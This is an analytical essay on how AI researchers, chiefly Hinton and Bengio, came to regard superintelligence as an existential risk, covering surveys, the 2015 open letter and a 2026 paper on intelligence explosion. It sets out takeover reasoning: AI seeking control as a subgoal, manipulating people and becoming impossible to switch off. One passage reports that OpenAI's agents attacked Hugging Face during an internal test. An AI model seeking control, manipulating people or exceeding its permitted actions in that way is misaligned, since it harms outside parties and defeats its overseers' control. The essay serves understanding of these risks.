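|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is too far off to foresee, so 74 of the 80 fellows would count as agreeing with him.

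Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the poll had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that the same numbers would support the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom himself thought that expert surveys gave too little probability to late dates.

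This reply refutes the headline, because a forecast of when something will happen doesn't show whether the forecaster fears it. People who expect severe climate change in forty years, for example, may be very worried about it now.

Dafoe and Russell were less convincing when they cited another survey as a better one. Bostrom had polled the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 of them replied, according to Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The 15 percent figure also combines outcomes that are merely bad on balance with existential catastrophe. The survey shows that some leading researchers were concerned, but not how many feared extinction.

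Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, also criticised Etzioni's question as ambiguous and its answer options as too coarse. In early 2017 he asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences when computers would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median answers were 2035 for a 10 percent chance, 2061 for a 50 percent chance and 2109 for a 90 percent chance. A researcher with those views might well have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, which had no way to record that they also saw a one in ten chance of human-level AI within 18 years. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than human-level AI.

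Walsh names Feigenbaum and Geoffrey Hinton among the fellows who replied to Etzioni. Hinton's answer is not public, but none of the fellows who replied predicted superintelligence within ten years, so he must have thought in 2016 that it was more than a decade away or would never come.

Etzioni responded to Dafoe and Russell on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he repeated that scientists should judge the risk from data. He did not address the objection that his data were about something else.

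### Signing the open letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, had already tried to write an open letter that both sides could accept. About 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2015 for a private three-day conference on AI safety, which led to the letter. Galef (2015) announced the letter on the institute's website on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it.

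CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* names LeCun as a signatory of the open letter, and a May 2015 blog post, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*, lists him along with Hinton and Bengio. The post does not name Ng as a signatory, so it is unclear whether he signed. Etzioni signed, although he thought one-sided press coverage of the risks was harming the field's reputation. Bostrom signed too, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about superintelligence for years.

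People who disagreed so strongly could all sign the letter because it only recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". It said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Signatories did not have to believe that superintelligence was possible, let alone that it might kill everyone. The accompanying research document had a section on superintelligence, but it also covered many other subjects.

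Some of the people behind the letter wanted it to calm the public. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to it, said so in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He called an AI takeover "one angle that you could worry about", but said it was not a big worry for him and his colleagues, and thought that "a few people" could study it. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, said the letter was meant to show that AI researchers were responsible, and was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. Elon Musk, who also signed, gave the institute 10 million dollars for research that same week and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover.

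A signature from January 2015 is therefore poor evidence of what the signer thought about extinction. It does not show that Hinton and Bengio were already worried or that LeCun's later dismissals were hypocritical.

But it does show that the sceptics accepted part of Bostrom's argument. Selman wanted research to ensure that systems with high-level goals don't achieve them in dramatically unexpected ways. His example, a mortgage company's program that invades an applicant's privacy, is misalignment on a small scale. LeCun signed a call for research on the same problem, and in 2019 he agreed with Russell that designing good objectives is hard. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that only very stupid people would get a superintelligent machine's objective wrong.

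## What changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind?

Hinton mostly changed his mind about when machines would become more intelligent than people. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control such machines, but he did not expect even human-level AI before 2070. In early 2023 he came to think that machines might overtake people within 5 to 20 years. Language models had turned out far more capable than he had expected, and he had concluded that digital computers can share what they learn in a way that brains can't.

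### Hopeless in 2015, unworried in 2018

Hinton and Bostrom spoke at a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London in 2015. Khatchadourian found them talking as it ended, and he describes the conversation in his New Yorker profile of Bostrom, titled *The Philosopher of Doomsday* online (2015). Hinton said that human-level AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070", and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

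Hinton was probably borrowing the phrase from Bostrom. Earlier that day, an audience member had objected that people can't control even basic computer worms. Bostrom replied that some people think controlling AI is hopeless while others think the problem will solve itself, and that both beliefs give people an excuse to do nothing now.

Bostrom asked Hinton whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, then, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet" and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

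Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton replied that a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. This is close to the last step of Bostrom's argument, in which people lose control to a more capable opponent.

It would be wrong to call this a dismissal. Hinton accepted the danger and thought there was little anyone could do about it.

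Hinton came closer to dismissing the threat of superintelligence in 2018, in his interview with Ford for the Packt Publishing collection. He named "two existential threats that are much bigger than AI": global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student making a lethal, highly contagious virus with a long incubation time. He said people should worry about those and "not ultra-intelligent systems". He saw only a very small chance that a machine would hold its own in a two-hour conversation before the end of the next decade, and he thought it would be quite a long time before neural networks could reason as well as people.

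The best description of Hinton's view before 2023 is that superintelligence was a real but remote danger. "Dismissed" fits the 2018 interview in that he told people not to worry about superintelligence, but he was ranking it as a smaller threat than nuclear war. He didn't call the danger unreal in either conversation, whereas LeCun did say that about the fast takeoff.

In May 2023 a reporter for the New Statesman asked Hinton why the prospect of human-level AI in 2070 had not alarmed him at the time. Hinton said that things that will happen in his children's lifetime matter much more than things that won't, and added, "That's just how people are." His answer is frank, but it is a poor justification because a child born in 2015 will be only 55 in 2070. Russell had used an imaginary asteroid due in 2069 to argue that nobody would wait for such a threat to arrive before acting.

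### Dating the change

Hinton had changed his mind by February 2023, when he emailed Roger Grosse, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto. Grosse told the New Statesman that Hinton was concerned about the rate of progress and thought there was "a good chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years". Hinton says their conversation encouraged him to leave Google and speak out.

Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and resigned on the last day of the month. The New York Times broke the news on 1 May. The next day, in MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he’s now scared of the tech* (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

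That article attributes much of Hinton's change of mind to GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. But Hinton had written to Grosse the month before, so GPT-4 probably strengthened a view he already held.

LeCun wrote on Twitter that Hinton had "only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago" and had not previously thought machines were anywhere close to human-level AI. LeCun was right about the timeline, but Hinton had been thinking about control since at least 2015, when he made the comparison with a child to Khatchadourian.

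Hinton's accounts of his earlier view don't quite agree. In a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, he said he had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. A few days later he told the New Statesman that he had always expected AI to catch up with the brain, but had not expected it to overtake the brain so quickly. The second account fits better with his 2015 remark about controlling things of greater intelligence, which would make little sense if he had thought such things were impossible.

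### The joke that PaLM explained

PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in April 2022, months before ChatGPT, helped change Hinton's mind. It could explain why a joke was funny, which Hinton had treated as a test of whether a machine understood what it read.

Explaining a joke is a fair test of reasoning. In one old joke, a man asks a librarian for books about paranoia, and she whispers, "They're right behind you." To explain it, a reader has to work out three things the text doesn't state: that "they" could mean the books or some pursuers, that the librarian means the books, and that a paranoid man would think of the pursuers. Hinton had told Ford that reasoning would be one of the last things neural networks learned to do well, but four years later PaLM seemed to be doing some of it.

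Hinton already knew the method behind PaLM, next-word prediction, and had described it to Ford in 2018. Years earlier, he and his students had trained a network to predict the next letters in a sentence. But he told MIT Technology Review that he had been slow to realise that such networks become good only at "a huge scale".

A critic can accept that PaLM explained the joke but still deny that it understood anything. Michael Luck, who directed an AI institute at King's College London, told the New Statesman that ChatGPT's sentences are only "a manipulation of text" with no meaning behind them. LeCun thought a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton replied that this was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. The journalist Joshua Rothman, who had stayed with Hinton, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton thinks these networks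 understand and reason just as people do.

Hinton called this the crux of his disagreement with LeCun, but it matters less than he suggested. Grosse pointed out that a system can be a threat whether or not it is conscious. It can also be a threat whether or not it understands in Luck's sense, because the threat depends on what it can do, such as explain jokes, write software and persuade people.

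The size of these networks surprised Hinton as well. He estimated that ChatGPT had about one trillion connections. The human brain has about 100 trillion, and he thought at least ten trillion of them store knowledge. Yet he said that language models know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person, in a talk described in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (May 2023). If a network stores that much more in a tenth as many connections, each connection stores 10,000 times as much as one in the brain.

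These figures are loose and cover the sort of knowledge that people write down. The brain also uses its connections to see, walk and catch a ball. But the comparison undermined an assumption that had guided Hinton's work, that evolution had found a better learning method than backpropagation. In 2018 he suspected that the brain does not use backpropagation, and said that whatever it uses instead would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems. By 2023 he thought backpropagation might be the better method.

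### What analog hardware showed him

In his last years at Google, Hinton worked on running neural networks on low-power analog hardware. The goal was to save energy, but the work also made him see what digital computers gain by using so much of it.

A digital chip stores numbers as strings of ones and zeros and multiplies them in many small switching steps. An analog chip can multiply them directly through the physics of its circuits. If a voltage represents the activity of an artificial neuron and the conductance of a component represents the strength of a connection, the current through the component is their product. Currents that meet on a wire add up by themselves. Multiplying and adding is most of what a neural network does, so an analog chip could in principle run one on very little power, as the brain does.

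The drawback is that no two analog chips are exactly alike. A network that learns on one chip adapts to that chip's quirks, so its connection strengths (weights) won't work properly on another. When the chip fails, what the network has learned is lost. Hinton called this "mortal computation" in his December 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*.

Digital computers don't have this problem. The weights are exact numbers, so an engineer can copy them to another machine and get a network that behaves identically. In the talk that Brown reported, Hinton called this "immortality", but said "it's not for us".

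### How copies pool what they learn

Exact copying also lets many machines learn as one, which is the main reason that Hinton came to think digital intelligence may be the better form. It works like this:

1. Engineers put identical copies of one network on many machines.
2. Each copy reads different data.
3. Each copy works out how its weights should change to reduce its errors on that data.
4. The copies exchange these changes and average them.
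5. Every copy makes the same averaged change, so the copies stay identical and each has learned from all the data.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is a rise of 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. They do this for every weight and then move on to new data.

Hinton illustrated the advantage with doctors, saying that one who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that one with a thousand would miss. As an invented example, if a disease affects one person in 100,000, a doctor with a thousand patients has about a 1 percent chance of ever seeing a case. A network whose copies have seen 100 million patients between them will have learned from about a thousand cases.

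Brains can't do this because no two of them have the same wiring. Even if somebody could read off the connection strengths, a connection in one brain has no exact counterpart in another to average it with. People have to learn from one another by imitation instead. One person shows how they respond to something, and the other adjusts until they respond similarly. Machine learning researchers call this distillation when one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Hinton gave Ford the example of Donald Trump's tweets, which he thought worked by showing followers how to react to a situation, not by telling them facts.

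As the tweets suggest, Hinton had much of this argument in 2018. He told Ford that "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths", and he expected advanced AI to consist of communities of systems, since one system could not see enough data. But he thought these systems would teach each other as people do, by passing on training experiences. He apparently did not yet see how large an advantage exact copies would have.

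### Speech against a network cable

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. Coupé and colleagues estimated in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019) that speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second across the languages they studied. A hypothetical network with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, would contain 16 trillion bits.

| Channel | Speed | Time to send 16 trillion bits |
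|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 bits per second | About 13,000 years |
| Fast network link | 100 billion bits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

The link is about 2.6 billion times faster. But the comparison leaves out a good deal, and most of the omissions favour people.

People can teach each other things without sending all their weights. "Don't eat those berries" takes a second or two to say and may save a life, because the listener already knows about berries and poison. A speaker can also address a million people at once, and people can learn from a book for centuries.

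But the copies have to exchange their changes repeatedly during training. Sending the whole set a thousand times over that link would take about 44 hours. The copies also have to be identical. Two companies' models with different designs can't average their weights any more than two people can, so one would have to learn from the other by distillation.

Hinton told his audience that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". This describes copies that are training together. The weights of 2023's chatbots did not change during conversations, so telling one copy a fact did not teach it to the others.

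Above all, the calculation measures how fast information moves, not how much anyone learns from it. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day for 80 years would take in about 66 billion bits, or 0.4 percent of the network's 16 trillion. People become competent adults from that speech and what they see and do. They learn far more from each example than language models do, which was Ng's point about translation.

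So the argument shows only that a digital system can have vastly more experience than a person, not that it is cleverer than a person who has had the same experience. If its owners can pay for the electricity, the additional experience may be enough to make it more capable.

### From better learners to dangerous ones

A machine that learns better than people is dangerous only if it does something people don't want. In May 2023, Hinton used the argument from instrumental goals to explain why one might. He worried that somebody would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and said that a system would quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". He added that machines that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would be very good at manipulating people, and so could get people to act for them.

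When the New Statesman's reporter asked whether people could simply switch off a threatening machine, Hinton said they would be completely dependent on it by then. The reporter also suggested that Hinton was attributing motives to language models that nobody knew they had. Hinton agreed that the motives of existing systems, if they had any, were unknown, but he still expected such systems to seek more control to achieve the goals people set them.

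He was much less certain of this than his most quotable lines suggest. In the same interview, he said "we're toast" but also that he was confident of none of his conclusions except that there was "not nothing to worry about". He said he believed in the danger intellectually but not emotionally, because it was too awful. Yet in *‘We may be history’*, published in The Spectator in early May 2023, he said he had been unable to sleep for months.

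### The new timeline and the departure from Google

Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer. That agrees well with his earlier statement about 2070, which was 47 years away in 2023. His new estimate, which he posted on Twitter that month, was 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), "without much confidence".

In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton said that nobody really knew what was going to happen and that he was "just sounding the alarm". He was right to be cautious, as his forecasting record is mixed. In 2016, he predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists.

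Hinton left Google partly because he was 75 and found it harder to remember the details that technical work requires. He also wanted to talk about safety without considering the effect on Google's business, which he said he couldn't do while the company paid him. He was not protesting against Google, and said his praise of it would be more credible once he had left. He said in his May talk that Google had done nothing wrong in developing AI, because competition between companies and between countries made its development inevitable.

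Prakash (2023) wrote in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton regretted his life's work, though according to Popular Science only a part of him did. Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton as consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. By 2025 he seems to have found the excuse more convincing. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said he didn't feel that guilty because without him things might have been "delayed a week or two".

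Much of the early coverage was about "bad actors" misusing AI, which had worried Hinton since at least 2015. He later distinguished misuse from the danger of an AI takeover. In an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that misuse accounts for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. He talks mainly about takeover because many people doubt that it is a real risk.

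### His probabilities

In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). He didn't derive the figure from a model. When critics accused him of predicting the end of humanity, he replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that he gives numbers to show the risk is serious. He made these remarks in an interview with the Guardian in autumn 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

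Hinton's bus analogy is a good way to explain why a 10 percent risk is large, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can accept the analogy.

In November 2026 Hinton became more alarmed after hearing Paul Christiano speak in Toronto, at the lecture series named after Hinton. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said there was roughly a 50% chance of a takeover within three years if the laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. Hinton said that, on Christiano's account, it could happen within 18 months. He said he found this terrifying and would tell a group of government leaders about it that Friday. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), a Turkish report, places him at a meeting of European Union leaders in Dublin on that day, 13 November.

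"It could happen within 18 months" leaves out the probability and the condition that Christiano gave in September. He had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 percent over three years, and his even-odds estimate assumed that nobody would slow the laboratories down. Hinton was also relying on another researcher's judgement, whereas in 2023 he had reasoned from his own work on hardware and experience of language models.

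### His proposals

In May 2023 Hinton said he had no solution. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it. He hoped countries would cooperate, because an AI takeover would be bad for all of them. He suggested to the New Statesman that people might keep AI dependent on them indefinitely.

By 2025 Hinton was proposing that engineers design superintelligent systems to care about people, with something like maternal instincts. The idea goes back to his conversation ten years earlier, when he gave a baby and its mother as his only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

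Evolution produced maternal instincts, but nobody knows how to produce them in a machine. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems have no urge to dominate because they did not evolve. The same reasoning implies that they have no urge to protect anyone. Hinton proposes a kind of goal that a machine should have, but this leaves the alignment problem unsolved, which is how to get a machine to have the intended goal.

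In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* (2026), he calls for governments to create an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Before releasing a model, a company would have to give the authority good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. He said the alternative was to treat AI as the world treated thalidomide, a drug sold in the 1950s that caused severe birth defects. He also supports a plan, backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries, for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and shared international standards, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026).

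He compared the attack on Hugging Face to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and thought an AI "Chernobyl" might follow in 2026 or 2027. He meant something like a week-long paralysis of the financial system. The world would recover, but the episode might persuade politicians to act. He had also become much harsher about the companies, telling the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would rather have the money.

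However, a licensing authority would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test, and a rule about releases doesn't cover a system that its developer is still testing.

### The September 2026 paper

Hinton co-authored a proposal that does cover such systems, with 21 others including Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before a company uses an AI system internally. The paper came out in September, and Olson (2026) reported on it on the 28th in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

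Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. AI systems do a growing share of the research and produce better AI systems, which do the research faster still. As evidence that this has begun, they cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

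Copying AI systems could also give a company far more researchers than the thousands that leading companies employ now. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

Good ideas get harder to find, however, so a larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

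A simplified calculation shows why 1 is the dividing line. If r is 1.5, doubling total effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same computers can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 71 percent of the time, and each later doubling is faster still. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.7 times while the work doubles, so each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

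Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would advance ten times faster than it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

The paper acknowledges that this condition is very uncertain. Its estimates come from limited historical data. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but if they do, the available data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training a model can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. The paper makes a good case for taking the possibility of an explosion seriously and for requiring companies to report what is happening inside them, but it doesn't show that an explosion is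 likely by any particular date.

Even so, Hinton's view had changed a lot since 2018, when he told people to worry about viruses and nuclear war instead. He described the change in a post on X on 3 October. According to 董's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, he wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe one might happen soon.

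### Did he credit a book?

In 2023, Hinton attributed his change of mind to language models, his hardware research and the conversation with Grosse. He did not credit *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* or *Human Compatible* in the interviews with MIT Technology Review and the New Statesman. The 2026 paper traces the idea of machines that design better machines to Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966, long before Bostrom wrote about it.

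Hinton may have read the books, and he certainly knew some of the argument. He had discussed AI with Bostrom in person in 2015 and had conceded that people would struggle to control a more intelligent machine. He then kept building neural networks at Google for more than seven years.

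## What changed Yoshua Bengio's mind?

Bengio changed his mind in early 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded him that human-level AI might be only 5 to 20 years away and further reading persuaded him that nobody knew how to control it. Russell's *Human Compatible* had already made him doubt in 2019 that control would be easy, but at the time he thought the problem was too distant to affect his own work.

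Most of this account comes from *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay Bengio published in August 2023. He was describing opinions he no longer held, and people often misremember their past opinions, but what he said publicly on the subject in 2018 and 2019 mostly supports the essay.

### Unconcerned in 2018

When Martin Ford asked about the warnings of Musk and Hawking, Bengio said he wasn't concerned, though it was "fine that some people study the question". He thought such fears might distract from autonomous weapons, manipulative advertising and biased data, which governments could address immediately.

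In the same Packt Publishing interview, he refused to guess when human-level AI would arrive. He said a guess was useless "because we have no clue", though he said it would not happen in the next few years. He borrowed a metaphor from LeCun, in which researchers climb a hill, see more hills behind it, and cannot tell how many are left.

Bengio said that nobody could know when human-level AI would arrive. It could therefore have been near, as could the breakthrough Ng was hoping for. Yet a few minutes later Bengio called the dangers "very long-term potential risks", which assumed that human-level AI was far off.

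He put figures on that assumption only in 2023, when explaining why he had dropped it. The essay says he used to expect human-level AI in "decades to centuries". *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives his old range as 20 to 100 years. He told David Remnick of The New Yorker Radio Hour that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected it in about 50 years. These figures are roughly compatible.

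In the essay, Bengio gives other reasons for his lack of concern. The systems in his laboratory seemed too incompetent to be threatening. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it. Ng made the same argument. In the FAQ, Bengio has an imaginary sceptic ask whether anyone could have written rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers flew, and replies, "I used to think exactly like this."

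Bengio had come across the idea of existential risk from AI well before he read a book about it. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, he said he had first encountered it about a decade earlier. Around then he supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was very worried about it. Bengio said he "didn't really pay too much attention", because the danger seemed so far away that he couldn't see what anyone could do.

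### Reading *Human Compatible*

Bengio read a preprint of Russell's book in 2019 and gave the publisher an endorsement, which Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI, reproduced in its announcement *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). Bengio wrote that the book addresses "a fundamental challenge for humanity", machines that do what people ask but not what they really intend. He called it "essential reading if you care about our future".

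People tend to be generous in endorsements, and Bengio didn't say in his that Russell's book had changed his mind. Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner known for his work on causality, wrote in another endorsement on the same page that the book "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns about controlling superintelligent machines. Bengio praised Russell's choice of problem but didn't say how soon anyone would face it.

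That fits what he wrote in the essay four years later. He says the book made him more aware of a possible existential risk. By his account, he understood the argument about misalignment intellectually, but had "not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still thought that AI research was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought existential risk deserved attention, but would matter only in the distant future. His comments in the Facebook debate that autumn, when he said such machines were "not for tomorrow", show that he held this view at the time.

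The book did make Bengio less confident that people could control machines smarter than themselves. He told Obsolete that five or ten years earlier, if asked whether such machines would be dangerous, he might have answered that "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". After reading Russell, he began to realize that this was not so easy. But he still thought such machines were far off, which was enough to keep him comfortable. He carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way", as he puts it in the essay.

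Hinton made the same distinction between understanding an argument and feeling it when he described himself in 2023, after he had begun to warn people, so it may be more than an excuse. Bengio's case also has a less emotional explanation. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is 50 or 100 years away can accept everything Russell says about misalignment and still think that somebody else should work on it later.

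### Looking for ChatGPT's mistakes

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found that it gave incoherent answers in unusual cases, and took this as a sign that it was still a long way from what he calls system 2 abilities.

The term comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognising a friend's face, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 38 by 47 in one's head. Deep learning had long been good at System 1 tasks. Bengio told Ford in 2018 that researchers were trying to extend it to System 2, including reasoning and planning, and that he thought this was partly how the field would reach human-level AI. He had worked on the problem for almost a decade, so he knew where to look for a language model's weaknesses.

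Within a month or two, however, he was more impressed by what ChatGPT got right. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test", a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but it usually produced at least "the appearance of reasoning". Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour that most researchers had expected that level of competence to take perhaps another 10 or 20 years.

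ChatGPT surprised Bengio because it used language far better than he had thought a system trained mainly on text could. In his 2018 interview, he told Ford that earlier attempts to teach computers language had relied on making them read "lots and lots of text". He thought a computer would struggle to learn the meaning of words that way unless researchers linked the words to images, videos or objects in the real world, an approach called grounded language learning.

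The mistake was odd because he had helped to invent the method. Around 2000 he built early neural networks that modelled text by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings. His group later worked on attention, which lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most at each step. Attention led to the transformer, the network design behind large language models. Bengio knew these components as well as anyone did, but like Hinton, he did not foresee what they would do at a much larger scale.

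### Why GPT-4 changed the date

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Bengio saw clear progress in its system 2 abilities. This troubled him more than ChatGPT's fluency because of how he thought OpenAI had achieved it. His reasoning in the essay goes roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI needs system 2 abilities.
2. Several researchers, including Bengio in his own papers, had argued that existing methods lacked some of the ingredients for them.
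3. GPT-4 was better at system 2 tasks than its predecessor, probably without any fundamental change in design, just more computing power and longer training or better data.
4. Bengio had spent over two years on a new training method that might close the rest of the gap.
5. So human-level AI could be much nearer than he had thought.

The third step is an inference, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, and Bengio says only that it is "likely". The fourth step is weaker because researchers often overestimate how much their current project will achieve, as Bengio himself warns with his metaphor about hills. A method that "could potentially" close the gap might also reveal another one.

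Bengio raises the same objection in the FAQ, where an imaginary sceptic uses the metaphor with mountains instead of hills and asks why this time should be different. Bengio answers "Very true", and says his concern doesn't depend on bigger models being enough. He says there might be a major obstacle that nobody can see yet, "or maybe not". Companies were spending billions of dollars to close the known gaps, and he had just seen the field move much faster than he expected.

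Bengio used the hill metaphor in 2018, when he was unconcerned, and again in 2023, when he was alarmed. He still didn't know how many hills were left, but he had changed his mind about what people should do while they didn't know. His later view on this is more consistent because it doesn't assume that an unknown date is a distant one.

His new estimate is another matter. The table sets out what he said about dates.

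| Source | Earlier expectation | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with Ford, 2018 | No date, but not in the next few years | |
| Essay, 2023 | Decades to centuries for human-level AI | 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence |
| FAQ, 2023 | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, with 95 percent confidence |
| The New Yorker Radio Hour, 2023 | About 50 years for human-level AI | Something smarter than people in "as few as five years" |

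The essay and the FAQ are hard to reconcile. If Bengio divided the remaining probability evenly between "sooner" and "later", the essay gives a 5 percent chance that human-level AI takes more than 20 years, while the FAQ gives a 2.5 percent chance that superhuman AI takes that long. Superhuman AI can't arrive before human-level AI, so its chance of taking more than 20 years can't be lower. An uneven division would remove the contradiction, but the more natural explanation is that the percentages express his confidence and he didn't calculate them.

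These estimates are also very confident. Even the one in the essay leaves at most a 10 percent chance that human-level AI will take longer than 20 years, though Bengio had said five years earlier that nobody had a clue. In the same essay, he asks researchers to avoid overconfident statements. The case for taking the danger seriously does not need such a narrow range. As Bengio himself argues, it is enough that nobody can rule out human-level AI within a few years.

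### What Hinton added

Bengio worried about how capable the machines would be, as well as how soon they would arrive. On capability, he credits a talk that Hinton gave at Cambridge in May 2023. He took from it that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically be superhuman, because digital computers can share what they learn much faster than people can.

If Hinton is right, AI will surpass the human level soon after reaching it, rather than staying there for years while people get used to it. That may be why Bengio gave the same range of years for both milestones.

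Hinton's talk came too late to have started the change, but it gave Bengio a better argument for a conclusion he was already reaching. He had signed a public letter calling for a pause two months before the talk. The essay describes his concern as growing gradually over the winter and spring of 2023, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both come before Hinton in its account.

It is harder to judge how much students and colleagues influenced Bengio. When Remnick asked whether the warnings might sound like an old guard complaining about a new generation, Bengio answered, "My students are concerned." The essay thanks fifteen people, including Krueger, but authors also thank people for commenting on drafts. Bengio doesn't say that any of them persuaded him, and Krueger, at least, had failed to do so a decade earlier.

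### The letter of March 2023

The letter, which the Future of Life Institute organised, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio stressed on The New Yorker Radio Hour that it asked for a halt only to work on the most powerful systems, not to all AI research.

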